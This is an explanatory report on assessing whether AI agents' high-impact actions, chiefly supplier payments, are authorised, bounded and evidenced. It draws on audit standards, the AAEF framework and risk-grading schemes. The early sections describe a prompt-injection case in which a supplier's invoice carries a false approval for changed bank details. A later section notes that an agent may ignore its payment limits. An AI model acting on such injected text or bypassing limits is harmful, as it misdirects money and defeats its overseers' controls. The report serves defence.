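# Action assurance: how organisations assess whether high-impact automated actions are authorised, bounded and evidenced

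## What action assurance is, and how it differs from audit and governance

Action assurance means assessing, from evidence, whether an automated action or a class of such actions was authorised, within limits and adequately recorded. Typical examples are payments, decisions on benefit claims and changes to live computer systems, which can affect people's money, rights or safety. The name dates from 2026 and comes from work on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. Auditors, security and safety engineers and administrative lawyers developed most of the methods earlier, for people and simpler machines.

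The rest of this report uses an invented example. A firm uses an AI agent to pay 10,000 supplier invoices a month. Of these, 9,000 are for less than £1,000 and average £200, 900 are for between £1,000 and £7,500 and average £3,000, and 100 are for more than £7,500 and average £40,000. The agent pays out about £8.5 million a month, nearly half of it in the hundred largest payments. One payment in 1,000, or ten a month, is wrong because the agent pays the wrong amount, uses the wrong account, or pays an invoice the firm had already paid. The firm can have a person review a payment before it goes out. Each review costs £6, and reviewers catch 80% of the wrong payments they look at.

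One of the hundred is a payment of £40,000. A member of the firm's board who was not there when it went out might want to know whether someone with the power to permit the payment did so, whether it stayed within the limits of that permission, and what evidence shows this. The limits might include a maximum amount, a list of suppliers or an end date. Without records, the board member would have to take someone's word for the answers to the first two questions.

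### From model output to action

The language model at the core of the agent produces text, some of which is meant for other software. This text, known as a tool call, names a tool, such as the bank's payment interface, and gives the values to use with it (supplier, account, amount). A program around the model, the dispatcher, reads the tool call and runs the tool, which moves the money. The simplest dispatcher takes a few lines of code and runs whatever tool call the model outputs, treating it as permission to act even though nobody has authorised the payment.

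It also opens the payment system to anyone who can put text in front of the model. Suppliers write their own invoices, so a dishonest one could add a line saying that the finance director has already approved a change of bank details. The model treats that line and the finance director's real instructions alike, as context. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

A better model would make fewer mistakes and fall for fewer tricks, which would help with the ten wrong payments. It would not answer the board member's question, because the firm decides what is authorised. Whether the agent may pay £40,000 to this supplier depends on what the finance director decided and whether that decision still stood at the moment of payment. A payment can be correct but unauthorised if the agent pays the right amount to the right supplier for a genuine invoice, a day after the finance director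 suspended all payments to that supplier. It can also be authorised but wrong, as when a duplicate invoice satisfies every rule the firm has written. The agent's accuracy rate of 999 in 1,000 is the same whichever payment is being examined, so the board member cannot use it to tell whether this one was good or bad.

A model's explanation of its own action is not independent evidence that the action was right, because it comes from the same source. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) separates explanation from evidence. An explanation may help a person follow what happened, but the claim that an action was right should rest on things the person can inspect independently of the AI, such as logs, test results and records of where data came from. A model's behaviour in conversation is also a poor guide to its behaviour with tools. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026), a review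 of research on agents, cites a study by Cartagena and Teixeira in which a model's refusal of a harmful request in text did not reliably carry over to its tool calls.

### Horishita's framework

The name "action assurance" comes from Kazuma Horishita, a practitioner who writes on DEV Community, a blogging site for software developers. *Model Output Is Not Authority* (Horishita, 2026) presented a draft called the Agentic Authority and Evidence Framework (AAEF) on 25 April 2026. The framework is a catalogue of controls (measures that prevent, limit, detect or correct unwanted actions, or produce evidence about them) with guidance for assessing them. The article's principle is that a model may propose an action, but the proposal does not authorise it. For example, an administrator's approval reported in an email in the model's context counts only if it is also recorded in the system where the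 firm keeps its approvals.

Horishita built the framework around five questions: who or what acted, on whose behalf, with what authority, whether the action was allowed at the point of execution, and what evidence proves what happened. For the £40,000 payment, answering the first three means identifying which running copy of the agent sent it, for which department, under whose permission and up to what amount. The fourth question is separate from the third because permissions expire and people withdraw them. A permission that is valid when the agent reads the invoice in the morning may no longer be valid when it pays in the afternoon.

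The architecture followed in the second version. Horishita, in *AAEF v0.2.0*, divides the path from proposal to effect into four layers:

- **Model:** the AI's output proposes an action.
- **Authority:** a separate component compares the proposal with policy and with the permissions then in force, and decides.
- **Enforcement:** the component that actually runs the tool lets through only what the authority layer allowed.
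- **Evidence:** a further component records the proposal, the decision and the result.

The split between authority and enforcement is the least obvious of these and probably the most useful. A decision to allow a payment doesn't guarantee that the same payment reaches the bank, because someone or something could change the account number in between. Horishita's *Separating Agent Tool Calls from Authorization and Evidence* therefore ties each decision to a digital fingerprint of the exact action. If the account number changes after the decision, the fingerprint no longer matches and the dispatcher refuses the payment. The bank interface still runs its own permission checks, since the agent-side check settles only whether a proposal may reach the bank.

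In the April sample code, the program stopped as soon as the authority layer refused an action and wrote a record only after a tool had run, so refusals left no trace. The later version records decisions, including refusals, before any tool runs, and blocks a high-impact action if the record cannot be written. This matters to the firm because a blocked attempt to send £40,000 to an unknown account may be the most informative event of the month.

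AAEF had 34 controls in version 0.1.3 and 44 in version 0.2.0. The ten new areas include evidence of actions that did not go ahead, emergency override, and holding back when an instruction is materially ambiguous. Version 0.2.0 also listed high-impact actions and sorted controls by type, both of which are relevant to how a firm matches controls to risk. Horishita's *AAEF v0.6.0* added planning material for implementers, operators, lawyers, security architects and executives, and left the existing controls unchanged.

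Horishita says that AAEF is not a certification scheme, an audit opinion or a claim of legal compliance, and that it does not replace login and permission protocols or wider frameworks for AI governance. Following it does not guarantee that a model reasons correctly, that anyone detects a prompt injection, that a human approval is meaningful, or that the evidence is complete. A small program checks that the catalogue is consistently structured, but it cannot check whether the controls are the right ones.

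This is one practitioner's draft, published for public comment. It appears to have no public adopters and no independent review so far, and Horishita's articles describe no trial in a working organisation. The best argument for calling action assurance a discipline is that others have reached nearly the same ideas. *Right to History* (2026), which dates from February, two months before AAEF, starts with the problem of how people can know what an agent did, prove it to third parties and verify that it stayed within authorised bounds. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes that a consequential action should go ahead only when independent parties have attested to its real-world preconditions, and describes the technical parts needed for this as well established. There are also two Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit to the internet's main standards body and which have no official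 standing. Das (2026), in *Computation Is Not Authority*, proposes a principle close to Horishita's, with hardware to enforce it. Schrock (2026), in *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects*, concentrates on the moment of execution, when several systems have each issued a valid document but the executing system still lacks a safe rule for joining them to the exact effect.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) offers seven questions to ask about a single consequential action. One of them has no counterpart among Horishita's five: who may challenge the action, who reviews the challenge, and what remedy follows. That question would probably matter most to a supplier whose genuine invoice the agent refuses to pay.

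This is convergence on a problem, but not yet agreement on criteria. The field also has no trained body of practitioners to apply such criteria, and no result shows that firms which follow the method pay fewer wrong invoices. For now, action assurance is better seen as an application of auditing and access control to a new kind of actor than as a discipline, and it is most fairly judged by what those older fields mean by their terms.

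### What the standards mean by assurance

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the vocabulary standard numbered 15026-1, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". In this vocabulary, a claim is a true-or-false statement about a precisely defined property, for a stated period and under stated conditions, with a limit on the uncertainty. "The agent is reliable" is too vague to qualify, but "Every payment above £7,500 in March went to a supplier that was on the approved list that day" is a claim that a single counterexample would disprove. An assurance case is the documented argument that links the evidence to the claim. The argument is sound only if its premises are true and its logic is valid.

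The scope of the 2025 edition excludes the assurance of services in ongoing operation, and a payment agent that runs month after month is one. The definition still applies well enough, but firms will have to work out for themselves how long a claim remains valid. AI researchers have also borrowed the engineers' wording. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes assurance activities, including evaluation and audit, as those that build justified confidence that an agent system meets its intended properties. Action assurance seeks that confidence about an action or a class of actions rather than about the system.

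The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015) is a national printing of the accountants' international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information. Under this standard, assurance involves at least three parties. The responsible party answers for the thing under examination, the practitioner gathers evidence about it, and the intended users rely on the practitioner's report. The practitioner compares the thing with criteria, which are benchmarks fixed for the engagement, and needs evidence that is sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality. The practitioner then writes a conclusion meant to raise the confidence of users other than the responsible party.

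In the firm, the finance director would be the responsible party for the agent's payments, the board would be the intended user, and the firm's payment policy would supply the criteria. The practitioner has to be somebody else. If the finance director reviews the agent's payments and is satisfied, the firm has a useful control, but the board has no assurance in the accountants' sense, because the person who checked the payments is also responsible for them.

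The engagement can take two forms. In an attestation engagement, the finance department reports, for example, that all 100 large payments in March complied with policy, and the practitioner tests that report. In a direct engagement, the practitioner measures the payments against the policy and reports the result. A direct engagement requires more work from the practitioner and suits cases where the department has never measured its own compliance.

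Assurance also comes in two levels, which readers of a report can easily confuse. With reasonable assurance, the practitioner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives an opinion, such as that the payments complied with the policy in all material respects. With limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk and concludes that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the payments broke the policy. ICPAK's *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), a note by Kenya's accountancy institute on a newer standard for sustainability reports, calls this a negative form of conclusion. Suppose ten of the month's 10,000 payments are wrong and a practitioner checks 100 picked at random. About nine times in ten, the sample would contain no wrong payments, and the negative conclusion would be true. A limited engagement may involve much more than one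 small sample, and ISAE 3000 requires a level of assurance that is meaningful to users, but a board should know which level it is getting. If the practitioner cannot reach the agreed level and a qualified conclusion would not be enough, ISAE 3000 requires them to disclaim a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw.

By this standard, AAEF provides only part of what assurance requires. Its controls can serve as criteria and its records as evidence, but it supplies no practitioner and no conclusion. A firm that adopts all 44 controls makes assurance possible but still needs someone to carry it out.

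### The same payment, seen from five places

Boards, managers and auditors all helped check payments long before agents existed. The table shows how action assurance relates to their activities.

| Activity | Question | Who asks it | When | Unit examined | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | What may the firm let software do, and how much risk will it bear? | The board | Before launch, then at intervals | The organisation | Policy, delegated powers, a stated appetite for risk |
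| Management control | Will this payment go through as we decided? | Managers, and the systems they run | Before, during and after each payment | A process and the actions in it | A payment released, held, refused or corrected |
| Action assurance | Was this payment authorised, within limits and adequately recorded? | An assessor who does not run the agent | After the payment, or before launch for a class of payments | One action or a class of actions | A conclusion on a stated claim, with its evidence |
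| Internal audit | Do governance, risk management and controls work? | Internal auditors, who answer to the board | According to an audit plan | A process or function over a period | A report to management and the board |
| External audit | Are the financial statements free of material misstatement? | An outside audit firm | Around the end of the financial year | The financial statements as a whole | An opinion for shareholders and other readers |

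The £40,000 payment shows how the rows differ. The board never sees it, but decided, perhaps a year earlier, that an agent could pay suppliers and that the finance director could set the terms. The managers' systems check the supplier against the approved list and the amount against the limit before they release the money. An assessor doing action assurance selects this payment, asks for the permission, the limit in force at that hour and the record of the decision, and then states whether they are consistent. Internal auditors might examine the same payment as one of several dozen, but they report on the payments process. The external auditor may never examine it, because £40,000 is only 0.04% of the roughly £102 million the firm pays its suppliers each year, and the accounts could give a fair picture even if the money had been stolen.

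The rows overlap. Internal auditors or an outside firm can carry out action assurance, which is a kind of engagement and needs no department of its own. It differs from the audits mainly because its conclusion has to hold for a particular action or a defined class of actions, whereas an auditor can correctly report that a process works well overall even if one payment was bad.

### Three lines and independence

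Large organisations usually divide these roles using the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body. Under the model, as set out in an IIA position paper, first-line staff deliver the firm's products and services and manage the risks of doing so. Second-line staff provide expertise, monitoring and challenge on risk, for example in compliance or information security. The third line is internal audit. All three lines work at the same time, not in sequence. Here the accounts team that runs the agent is the first line, the compliance staff who monitor its payments are the second, and the internal auditors are the third.

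Only the third line, internal audit, is independent of management. According to the IIA, that independence depends on internal auditors answering to the governing body, having unrestricted access to people and data, and planning and doing their work without interference. Second-line staff may challenge the accounts team hard and may even report directly to the board, but they remain part of management and are never fully independent of it. Internal auditors must also decline assurance work on anything they currently run or recently ran. If they use their knowledge of evidence to design the AI agent's payment records, for example, they can no longer give the board independent assurance on those records, and the firm will need someone else to do it.

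The IIA replaced that paper on 8 July 2026. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026), the new version is written mainly for the board and reaffirms that a head of internal audit who takes on second-line duties needs safeguards. It also favours more coordination among the lines, but practice lags behind. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals, which found that 60% of organisations had not started on a joint approach to assurance or were at an early stage, and 9% had a mature one. In most firms, a new question about the agent's payments will therefore fall to functions that do not yet share much of what they know.

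The model deals with the independence of people, but automated actions also need independent records. Even an internal auditor with perfect independence and unrestricted access learns little from a log that the agent could have rewritten. *Accountable partial understanding* argues that producing evidence is not enough when the agent that acts also controls the evidence, and that the two should be more strongly separated as actions become more consequential.

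### The charge of ritual

A long-standing criticism of assurance applies to action assurance too. Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that the spread of auditing through British public life had produced what the book's subtitle calls "rituals of verification". Auditors could not inspect all the work, so they inspected the organisation's own systems for controlling it. Organisations then made themselves auditable by producing the documents auditors wanted and changing their work to fit. Audits reassured people, but it was often unclear how much they showed about the quality of the work. When an audit failed, people usually demanded more auditing.

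The same could happen to the invoice firm. It could install the 44 controls, fill in AAEF's assessment worksheet with an owner and a target date on every row, and show the board a dashboard on which every payment has a complete record, yet still make ten wrong payments a month.

One reasonable reply is that the auditors Power describes turned to systems partly because nobody could read every transaction, and software weakens that reason. An agent can leave a record for each of 10,000 payments, and a program can compare them all with the list of permissions overnight. But this still checks only the records, not the payments themselves. A stronger reply is that many actions also leave a trace that the firm did not write. The bank's statement shows where the £40,000 went, and the supplier knows whether it arrived. An assessor who compares the firm's records with the bank's is checking the payment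 itself, or close to it. This works well for payments but less well for decisions such as refusing somebody a benefit, because no outside party has a record of the right answer.

Power's criticism therefore seems to apply to assurance that only checks whether controls exist, and much less to assurance that tests particular claims with outside evidence. The firm can roughly tell which kind it has by checking whether the assessors' work has led to any action. At ten wrong payments a month, 120 go out in a year. If the assessors have sent the board twelve clean reports on the whole payments run in that time, and have never caused anyone to hold a payment, change a rule or withdraw a permission, their work is the kind of ritual Power criticises.

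This worry matters now because AI assurance is already a business. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated in 2024 that 524 firms in the country were selling AI assurance goods or services, contributing about £1 billion a year to the economy. That count doesn't measure the quality of their work, which the department named as an obstacle in its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* of September 2025, along with shortages of skills, poor access to information about the systems under assessment, and too little innovation. The roadmap proposes a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics for assessors and work towards professional certification, and an £11 million fund for new methods. Certifying assessors is a reasonable first step while technical standards are immature. It does carry Power's risk, because the certificate is one more reassuring document,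 and a certified assessor still needs criteria to test the £40,000 payment against.

### From rules to single actions

Koch and Wellbrock's review examines what that something might be. On 17 April 2026, a week before Horishita's article, they searched research archives and the sites of standards bodies with eight sets of search terms, and kept 24 sources (fifteen research papers and nine official frameworks, standards or reports). They coded each by hand on eight points, including what it measured, where it placed control and what kind of evidence it involved. Comparing the groups, they found what they call a governance-to-action closure gap. Evaluation research shows whether an agent's results were good, and governance frameworks set out what the agent should be allowed to do, but neither specifies the point in a running system at which a rule is applied to a concrete action, or how anyone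 could later prove that the rule held.

The firm's board might rule, for instance, that large payments need a director's approval. Even if that policy is excellent, somebody still has to decide which program compares the amount with the threshold, whether it does so before the money leaves, what happens if the director is away, and where the approval is kept.

Koch and Wellbrock illustrate the gap with a purchasing agent that fails in three ways. In the first, the agent uses an out-of-date supplier record to send a valid-looking order to a supplier who is not approved. The task looks complete, but the check against the approved list was not enforced when the agent sent the order. In the second, the agent pauses for approval, but the system stores the approval without recording who gave it. The purchase may be fine, but nobody can show that it is. In the third, a crude rule blocks every supplier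 outside the catalogue, including one the firm needed in an emergency, a failure that more controls would not have fixed.

To decide where a rule belongs, they propose four yes-or-no tests. Can the system observe the relevant event before or at the moment of action (O)? Is the rule crisp enough for a machine to decide (D)? Can intervention come in time without defeating the task (T)? Can someone later reconstruct the evidence from logs, signatures and the like (A, for attestability)? For a rule r, the placement logic is:

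- enforce before the action, if O(r) ∧ D(r) ∧ T(r)
- rely mainly on checking afterwards, if A(r) ∧ ¬(O(r) ∧ D(r) ∧ T(r))

"Pay only approved suppliers" passes O, D and T, so the firm can block payments to anyone else. "Do not let a supplier split one large bill into several small ones" may fail on O when the first small invoice arrives, because the others do not exist yet, but the firm can find the pattern in its records at the end of the month. "Choose suppliers fairly" fails on D, and Koch and Wellbrock would leave it to human judgement with periodic audit. Some rules fail all four tests, and for those the firm has to rely on the system's design and on whom it buys the system from. Koch and Wellbrock add that a rule which fails on D or T is often in the wrong place, and that forcing it into software may stop good payments without making anyone safer.

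They also list seven items that a firm should be able to produce for any action that changes something in the outside world. These range from the identity and permission under which the agent acted to the reference number that the outside system, here the bank, gave the transaction. If a firm cannot produce them for a risky action, its claims about control are hard to check.

Koch and Wellbrock's finding that no single body of work covers all four layers of their framework is plausible, and the gap is easy to recognise, but their method made the finding almost inevitable. They kept a source only if it addressed at least one of four questions: what is measured, what obligations exist, where control applies, and what evidence later proves compliance. Each question corresponds to one layer of the framework they then built, so the finding partly reflects how they sorted the sources. They also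 conclude that the ISO standards define obligations but leave out the logic of execution. They acknowledge that this conclusion rests largely on public scope pages and summaries, since the full texts are behind a paywall. They predict that organisations which keep all seven items will settle disputes more cheaply than those which log only final results, but they ran no experiment, and nobody has yet tested the prediction.

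## Choosing controls according to the risk of an action

Every control takes staff time, causes delay or blocks some good payments. If the invoice firm had a person review all 10,000 payments, it would spend £60,000 a month guarding against wrong payments worth about £8,500. If it reviewed none, a £40,000 payment would get no more scrutiny than a £200 one. Organisations usually match the control to the risk, and the hard part is deciding how risky each action is. The *Checklist on human intervention of ADM* (2026), from the EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, calls for more formal and fail-safe human oversight of high-risk processing and accepts that lower-risk processing may justify a lighter approach.

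### What counts as high impact

Laws and frameworks define high impact in different ways. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers decisions about a person that a system makes without human involvement. According to the PANELFIT guidelines, the decision must also have a legal effect on the person or affect them to a similar degree, as refusing a benefit claim would. Under the UK's version, as LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) sets out, people have the right to obtain human intervention, give their views and contest the decision. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxes the UK's restrictions on such decisions.

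US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* summarises its definition of high-impact AI as systems whose outputs materially affect matters such as rights, services and safety. The memo lists examples, including medical devices and biometric identification. According to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*, an agency can waive some of the memo's safeguards but must publicly disclose the waiver. The reference site PolicyRisk listed the memo as in force in May 2026.

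The EU's AI Act identifies high-risk AI systems mainly from a list. Annex III names eight areas in which a system can count as high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas can be exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people.

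Horishita's framework, AAEF, defines high-impact actions most broadly, as those that can materially affect people, money, access, systems, sensitive data, legal obligations, security or the behaviour of other agents. Its eleven examples include payments, messages to outsiders, changes to access rights and handing a task to another agent.

The table applies the four tests to the £40,000 payment and, for contrast, to a hiring decision.

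| Test | The agent pays a company £40,000 | Software scores job applicants and a recruiter decides |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | No, because the decision is not about an individual | No, if the recruiter genuinely weighs up each applicant |
| OMB M-25-21, if a US agency did it | Probably not | Very probably |
| EU AI Act, Annex III | No, because paying suppliers is not on the list | Yes, because recruitment is on the list |
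| AAEF | Yes, because payments are on the list | Yes by the definition, though no example fits exactly |

The legal tests do not cover the payment because they mainly protect individuals and the public, and a misdirected £40,000 mainly harms the firm. The hiring decision falls outside Article 22 because of how it is made. In an example from the UK regulator, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a recruiter reads every score, profile and CV before deciding, which takes the decision outside the UK rules. The rejected applicant has lost just as much as if software had decided alone, so Article 22, which depends partly on how an organisation reaches a decision, is a poor guide to how much is at stake. Canada's federal rules avoid this problem. They cover systems that only support a decision as well as systems that make one, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on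 the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*.

The firm has to obey whichever of these laws apply to it, but none of them specifies which payments to check. AAEF does cover payments, but it puts a £200 payment in the same class as a £40,000 one, so the firm still has to grade them.

### Severity, reversibility and exposure

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is one of the more detailed official guides to grading agents' actions. IMDA issued the current version, 1.5, in May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* (2026) notes, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

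IMDA treats risk as a combination of impact (how bad the result would be) and likelihood. Impact depends partly on severity and reversibility. An agent can move a meeting it booked on the wrong day, but it cannot take back an email sent to an outsider. A bank transfer is also hard to reverse, because a recipient asked to return the money may refuse or disappear. Impact also depends on how many people or transactions are affected. A wrong entry in the firm's file of supplier bank details has more impact than a single wrong payment because it affects every later payment to that supplier.

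Exposure to untrusted input makes a bad action more likely because it allows prompt injection, and the invoice agent is highly exposed. Speed adds to the risk. IMDA warns that agents can act too fast for people to detect and stop an unauthorised action before it does harm.

One company in IMDA's framework has turned such factors into a working scheme. Dayos, an enterprise software firm, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before launch it scored each type of request on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

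- About 60% of requests, such as password resets, go to the agent alone, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks.
- About 30%, such as corrections to links between systems, go to the agent for diagnosis, but an engineer has to approve the fix.
- The remaining 10%, such as security changes, stay with people.

This is simple enough for staff to remember, and it ties each tier to a definite duty. The case study reports that the company saved $121,000 a year in licence fees, but it gives no error rates for any tier. Dayos's classification of a password reset as fully reversible also looks doubtful. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, the impostor can copy the victim's files before anyone reverses the reset, and reversing it will not undo that harm.

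### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government has one of the most developed schemes for tying duties to levels of risk. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies when a federal department uses a system to make or support an administrative decision about a client, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. It took effect in April 2019 and departments have to follow it, although Mabkhout points out in *Directive* that such instruments lack truly binding legal status.

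A department finds its system's level by completing the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire last updated on 28 May 2026. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points. A system that scores up to 25% of those points is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high) and above 75% is Level IV (very high). Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover measures that reduce the risk. If the department earns at least 80% of these points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The department completes the questionnaire when design begins and again before launch, and then publishes the result.

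The deduction can move a system to a lower level. Suppose a system scores 88 risk points, or 52%, which puts it in Level III. If it has 61 points for risk-reducing measures, it stays there. One more point takes it past the 80% mark, which reduces its risk score to 74.8 points, or 44%, and moves it to Level II.

The table shows the main duties at each level in the April 2023 text of the directive, and the changes that officials proposed in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024).

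| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV | Change proposed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts | Publishing in a journal no longer counts as a substitute |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus documentation of how the system works | As Level III | Notice at every level |
| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person decides | A person decides | At Levels I and II, people check quality and can override |
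| Explanation | General, published | General, published | Individual, for any refusal | Individual, for any refusal | Published explanation includes results of reviews and audits |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion | Training for everyone who builds, uses or manages the system |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board | Assistant deputy minister at Levels I and II |

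The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* says the amendment increases transparency, strengthens senior accountability and improves testing and monitoring. That fits the proposals, but the summary does not list the final duties for each level. The current questionnaire confirms that the type of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level, and that departments must approve as well as update their assessments.

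The changes matter most for the lowest-rated systems. Under the earlier rules, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gave a machine-learning system that helps manage a claims workload 30 points and placed it at Level I. The department therefore did not have to notify the public or obtain a peer review. A rule requiring notice at every level would at least let people know that such a system exists.

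Anyone copying the scheme should check how it weights the questions. Those about the decision and its impact carry at most 60 of the 169 points, while those about data carry 55. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and decision type, and no points elsewhere, would score 36% and fall in Level II, where it may decide alone. No real system would score zero on everything else, but a serious harm can still have too little effect on the total. A simple remedy is to put any action that is both severe and irreversible in the top level, whatever its score.

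The Canadian scheme also gives a single level to a whole system. If the invoice firm used it, all 10,000 payments would get the same level. Dayos grades types of action, which is closer to what the firm needs.

### Grading each request before it goes ahead

Organisations can also grade each request separately, just before the agent acts. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes a common format for doing this. It is another individual Internet-Draft, dated 24 August 2026.

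In Zagarella's process, the system obtains a measure of the request's risk, converts it into a required level of assurance, checks whether the request meets that level, and lets the action proceed only if it does. Requests that fall short are refused at an enforcement point, a component that an action must pass before it takes effect. For tasks that affect the outside world, the agent may act alone at the lowest level, prepares a draft for a person to confirm at a higher level, and waits for a person to authorise the action at the highest. The system records the risk measure, the method that produced it, the level required and whether the request met it. An assessor could use these records to see why, for example, a £200 payment and a £40,000 payment from the same agent faced different checks.

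The draft leaves its users to decide how to measure risk, which is a large omission because the rest depends on that measure. It does suggest how to adjust the levels over time. A single failed check immediately raises the requirement by one level, and the requirement falls again only after the share of passed checks has stayed above a threshold for a set period. Zagarella reasons that missing a safety problem is worse than checking too much for a while.

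This rule suits actions that almost never fail, but would probably be too strict for the firm's small payments. About nine of the ten wrong payments each month are small payments, or roughly one every three days. If later checks found them all, and the recovery period were longer than a few days, small payments would move to the top level and stay there. A person would then have to authorise all 9,000, at a cost of £54,000 a month. Zagarella also describes raising the level when the pass rate drops below a lower threshold. If that threshold were 99%, for example, the normal error rate of 0.1% would not trigger it, but a sudden increase still would.

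### When a review pays for itself

For payments, the firm can replace a general risk score with a calculation in pounds. A review is worth its cost if it prevents more loss, on average, than the £6 the firm spends on it. If the firm loses the whole of a wrong payment, a review pays when the catch rate times the error rate times the amount exceeds that £6:

0.8 × 0.001 × amount > £6

This gives a threshold of £7,500. The results for a month are as follows.

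| Payment size | Number | Mean amount | Loss prevented by reviewing all | Cost of reviewing all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under £1,000 | 9,000 | £200 | £1,440 | £54,000 |
| £1,000 to £7,500 | 900 | £3,000 | £2,160 | £5,400 |
| Above £7,500 | 100 | £40,000 | £3,200 | £600 |

Only the hundred largest payments justify individual review. Reviewing them saves the firm £2,600 a month after costs, and the other 9,900 can go out without review. Agents are commonly set up this way. IMDA describes four degrees of human involvement, and in one of them the agent works alone except at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount.

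The £7,500 threshold depends on how often payments are wrong, how many errors reviewers catch and how much money the firm recovers. It doubles to £15,000 if either the firm usually recovers half the money from a wrong payment or reviewers catch only 40% of errors. It falls to £3,750 if two payments in 1,000 are wrong instead of one. The firm should therefore measure these rates before relying on the threshold, and recalculate it when they change.

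### One fault, many wrong payments

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, so that one wrong payment doesn't change the chance that another is wrong. Software errors are often not independent. If an update to the supplier file shifted the account numbers down by one row, each small supplier's money would go to the next supplier on the list. The firm would misdirect all 9,000 small payments, a total of £1.8 million.

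The firm would miss this if it ranked its risks by expected loss alone. Nine separate errors a month, averaging £200 each, cost it about £1,800. A fault with a one-in-1,000 chance each month of misdirecting all the small payments has the same expected monthly cost, so the two risks would rank equally. The separate errors are a minor, steady expense, but the fault would probably cost nothing for years and then £1.8 million at once, which could leave the firm unable to pay its staff.

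Reviewing every small payment would still be poor value, but a fault that affects a whole batch is much easier to find than an isolated error, because the reviewer needs to notice only one wrong payment. If the reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each one, the chance of missing five in a row is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. It costs £30 per batch to check five payments before the batch is sent. The main danger is that the reviewer's screen takes its account numbers from the same faulty file, which would make all five payments look correct. The reviewer should compare the account numbers with a separate source, such as the bank details in the original supplier contract.

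Checking five payments would almost never find one of the ordinary errors, and reviewing only large payments would miss the fault in the small ones. The firm needs both controls, along with limits on the total the agent can pay out in a given period.

### Matching the type of control to the risk

Horishita sorts AAEF's controls into five types, and each does a different job for the firm:

- A preventive control stops a bad payment, as when the dispatcher refuses any account that is not on the approved list.
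- A detective control finds one, as when a program compares the firm's payments with the bank's statement overnight.
- An evidentiary control produces the records that an assessor will need, such as who approved a payment and when.
- A responsive control limits or repairs the damage, for example by suspending the agent and asking the bank to recall the money.
- A governance control settles who is responsible, as when the board names the finance director as the person who sets the agent's limits.

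Reversibility is usually the best guide to the balance between prevention, detection and response. If the agent pays a regular supplier twice, the firm can find the duplicate the next morning and deduct it from the next invoice, so detection and response are enough. If the agent sends £40,000 to a fraudster, the money may be gone by then, and only prevention will help. Detection also needs a response, so an overnight report of wrong payments is of little use if nobody has the job of reading it.

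Some controls that look preventive only make a prohibited action less likely. The firm could instruct the agent never to pay more than £7,500 without approval, and the agent would probably comply most of the time. But a malicious invoice might cause it to ignore the instruction, or it might lose track of the instruction during a long task. For the same reasons, IMDA's case study on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, recommends enforcing human approval through the surrounding system where possible. If the dispatcher holds any payment above the limit until it is approved, the limit applies whether or not the agent follows its instructions.

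### Writing a control requirement

Many policies contain sentences such as "The firm ensures appropriate human oversight of high-value payments." Nobody can test this. It leaves open which payments are high-value, what oversight is appropriate, who is responsible and what would prove that the oversight happened. A control requirement is a testable statement of what a control must achieve, for which actions, and what evidence would show it. The firm could rewrite the sentence like this:

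> The dispatcher must block any supplier payment above £7,500 unless the approvals system already holds a reviewer's approval of that exact supplier, account and amount. The head of accounts payable owns this control. The evidence for each payment is the approval, the dispatcher's decision and the matching line on the bank statement. The control fails if even one payment above £7,500 is made without prior approval.

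The rewritten version states the scope (supplier payments), the threshold (£7,500), an owner and the evidence. An assessor who finds 100 payments above £7,500 on the bank's statement for March should find 100 approvals, each dated before its payment. The word "exact" guards against a change of account after approval. The assessor needs separate evidence that the reviewer read the invoice properly.

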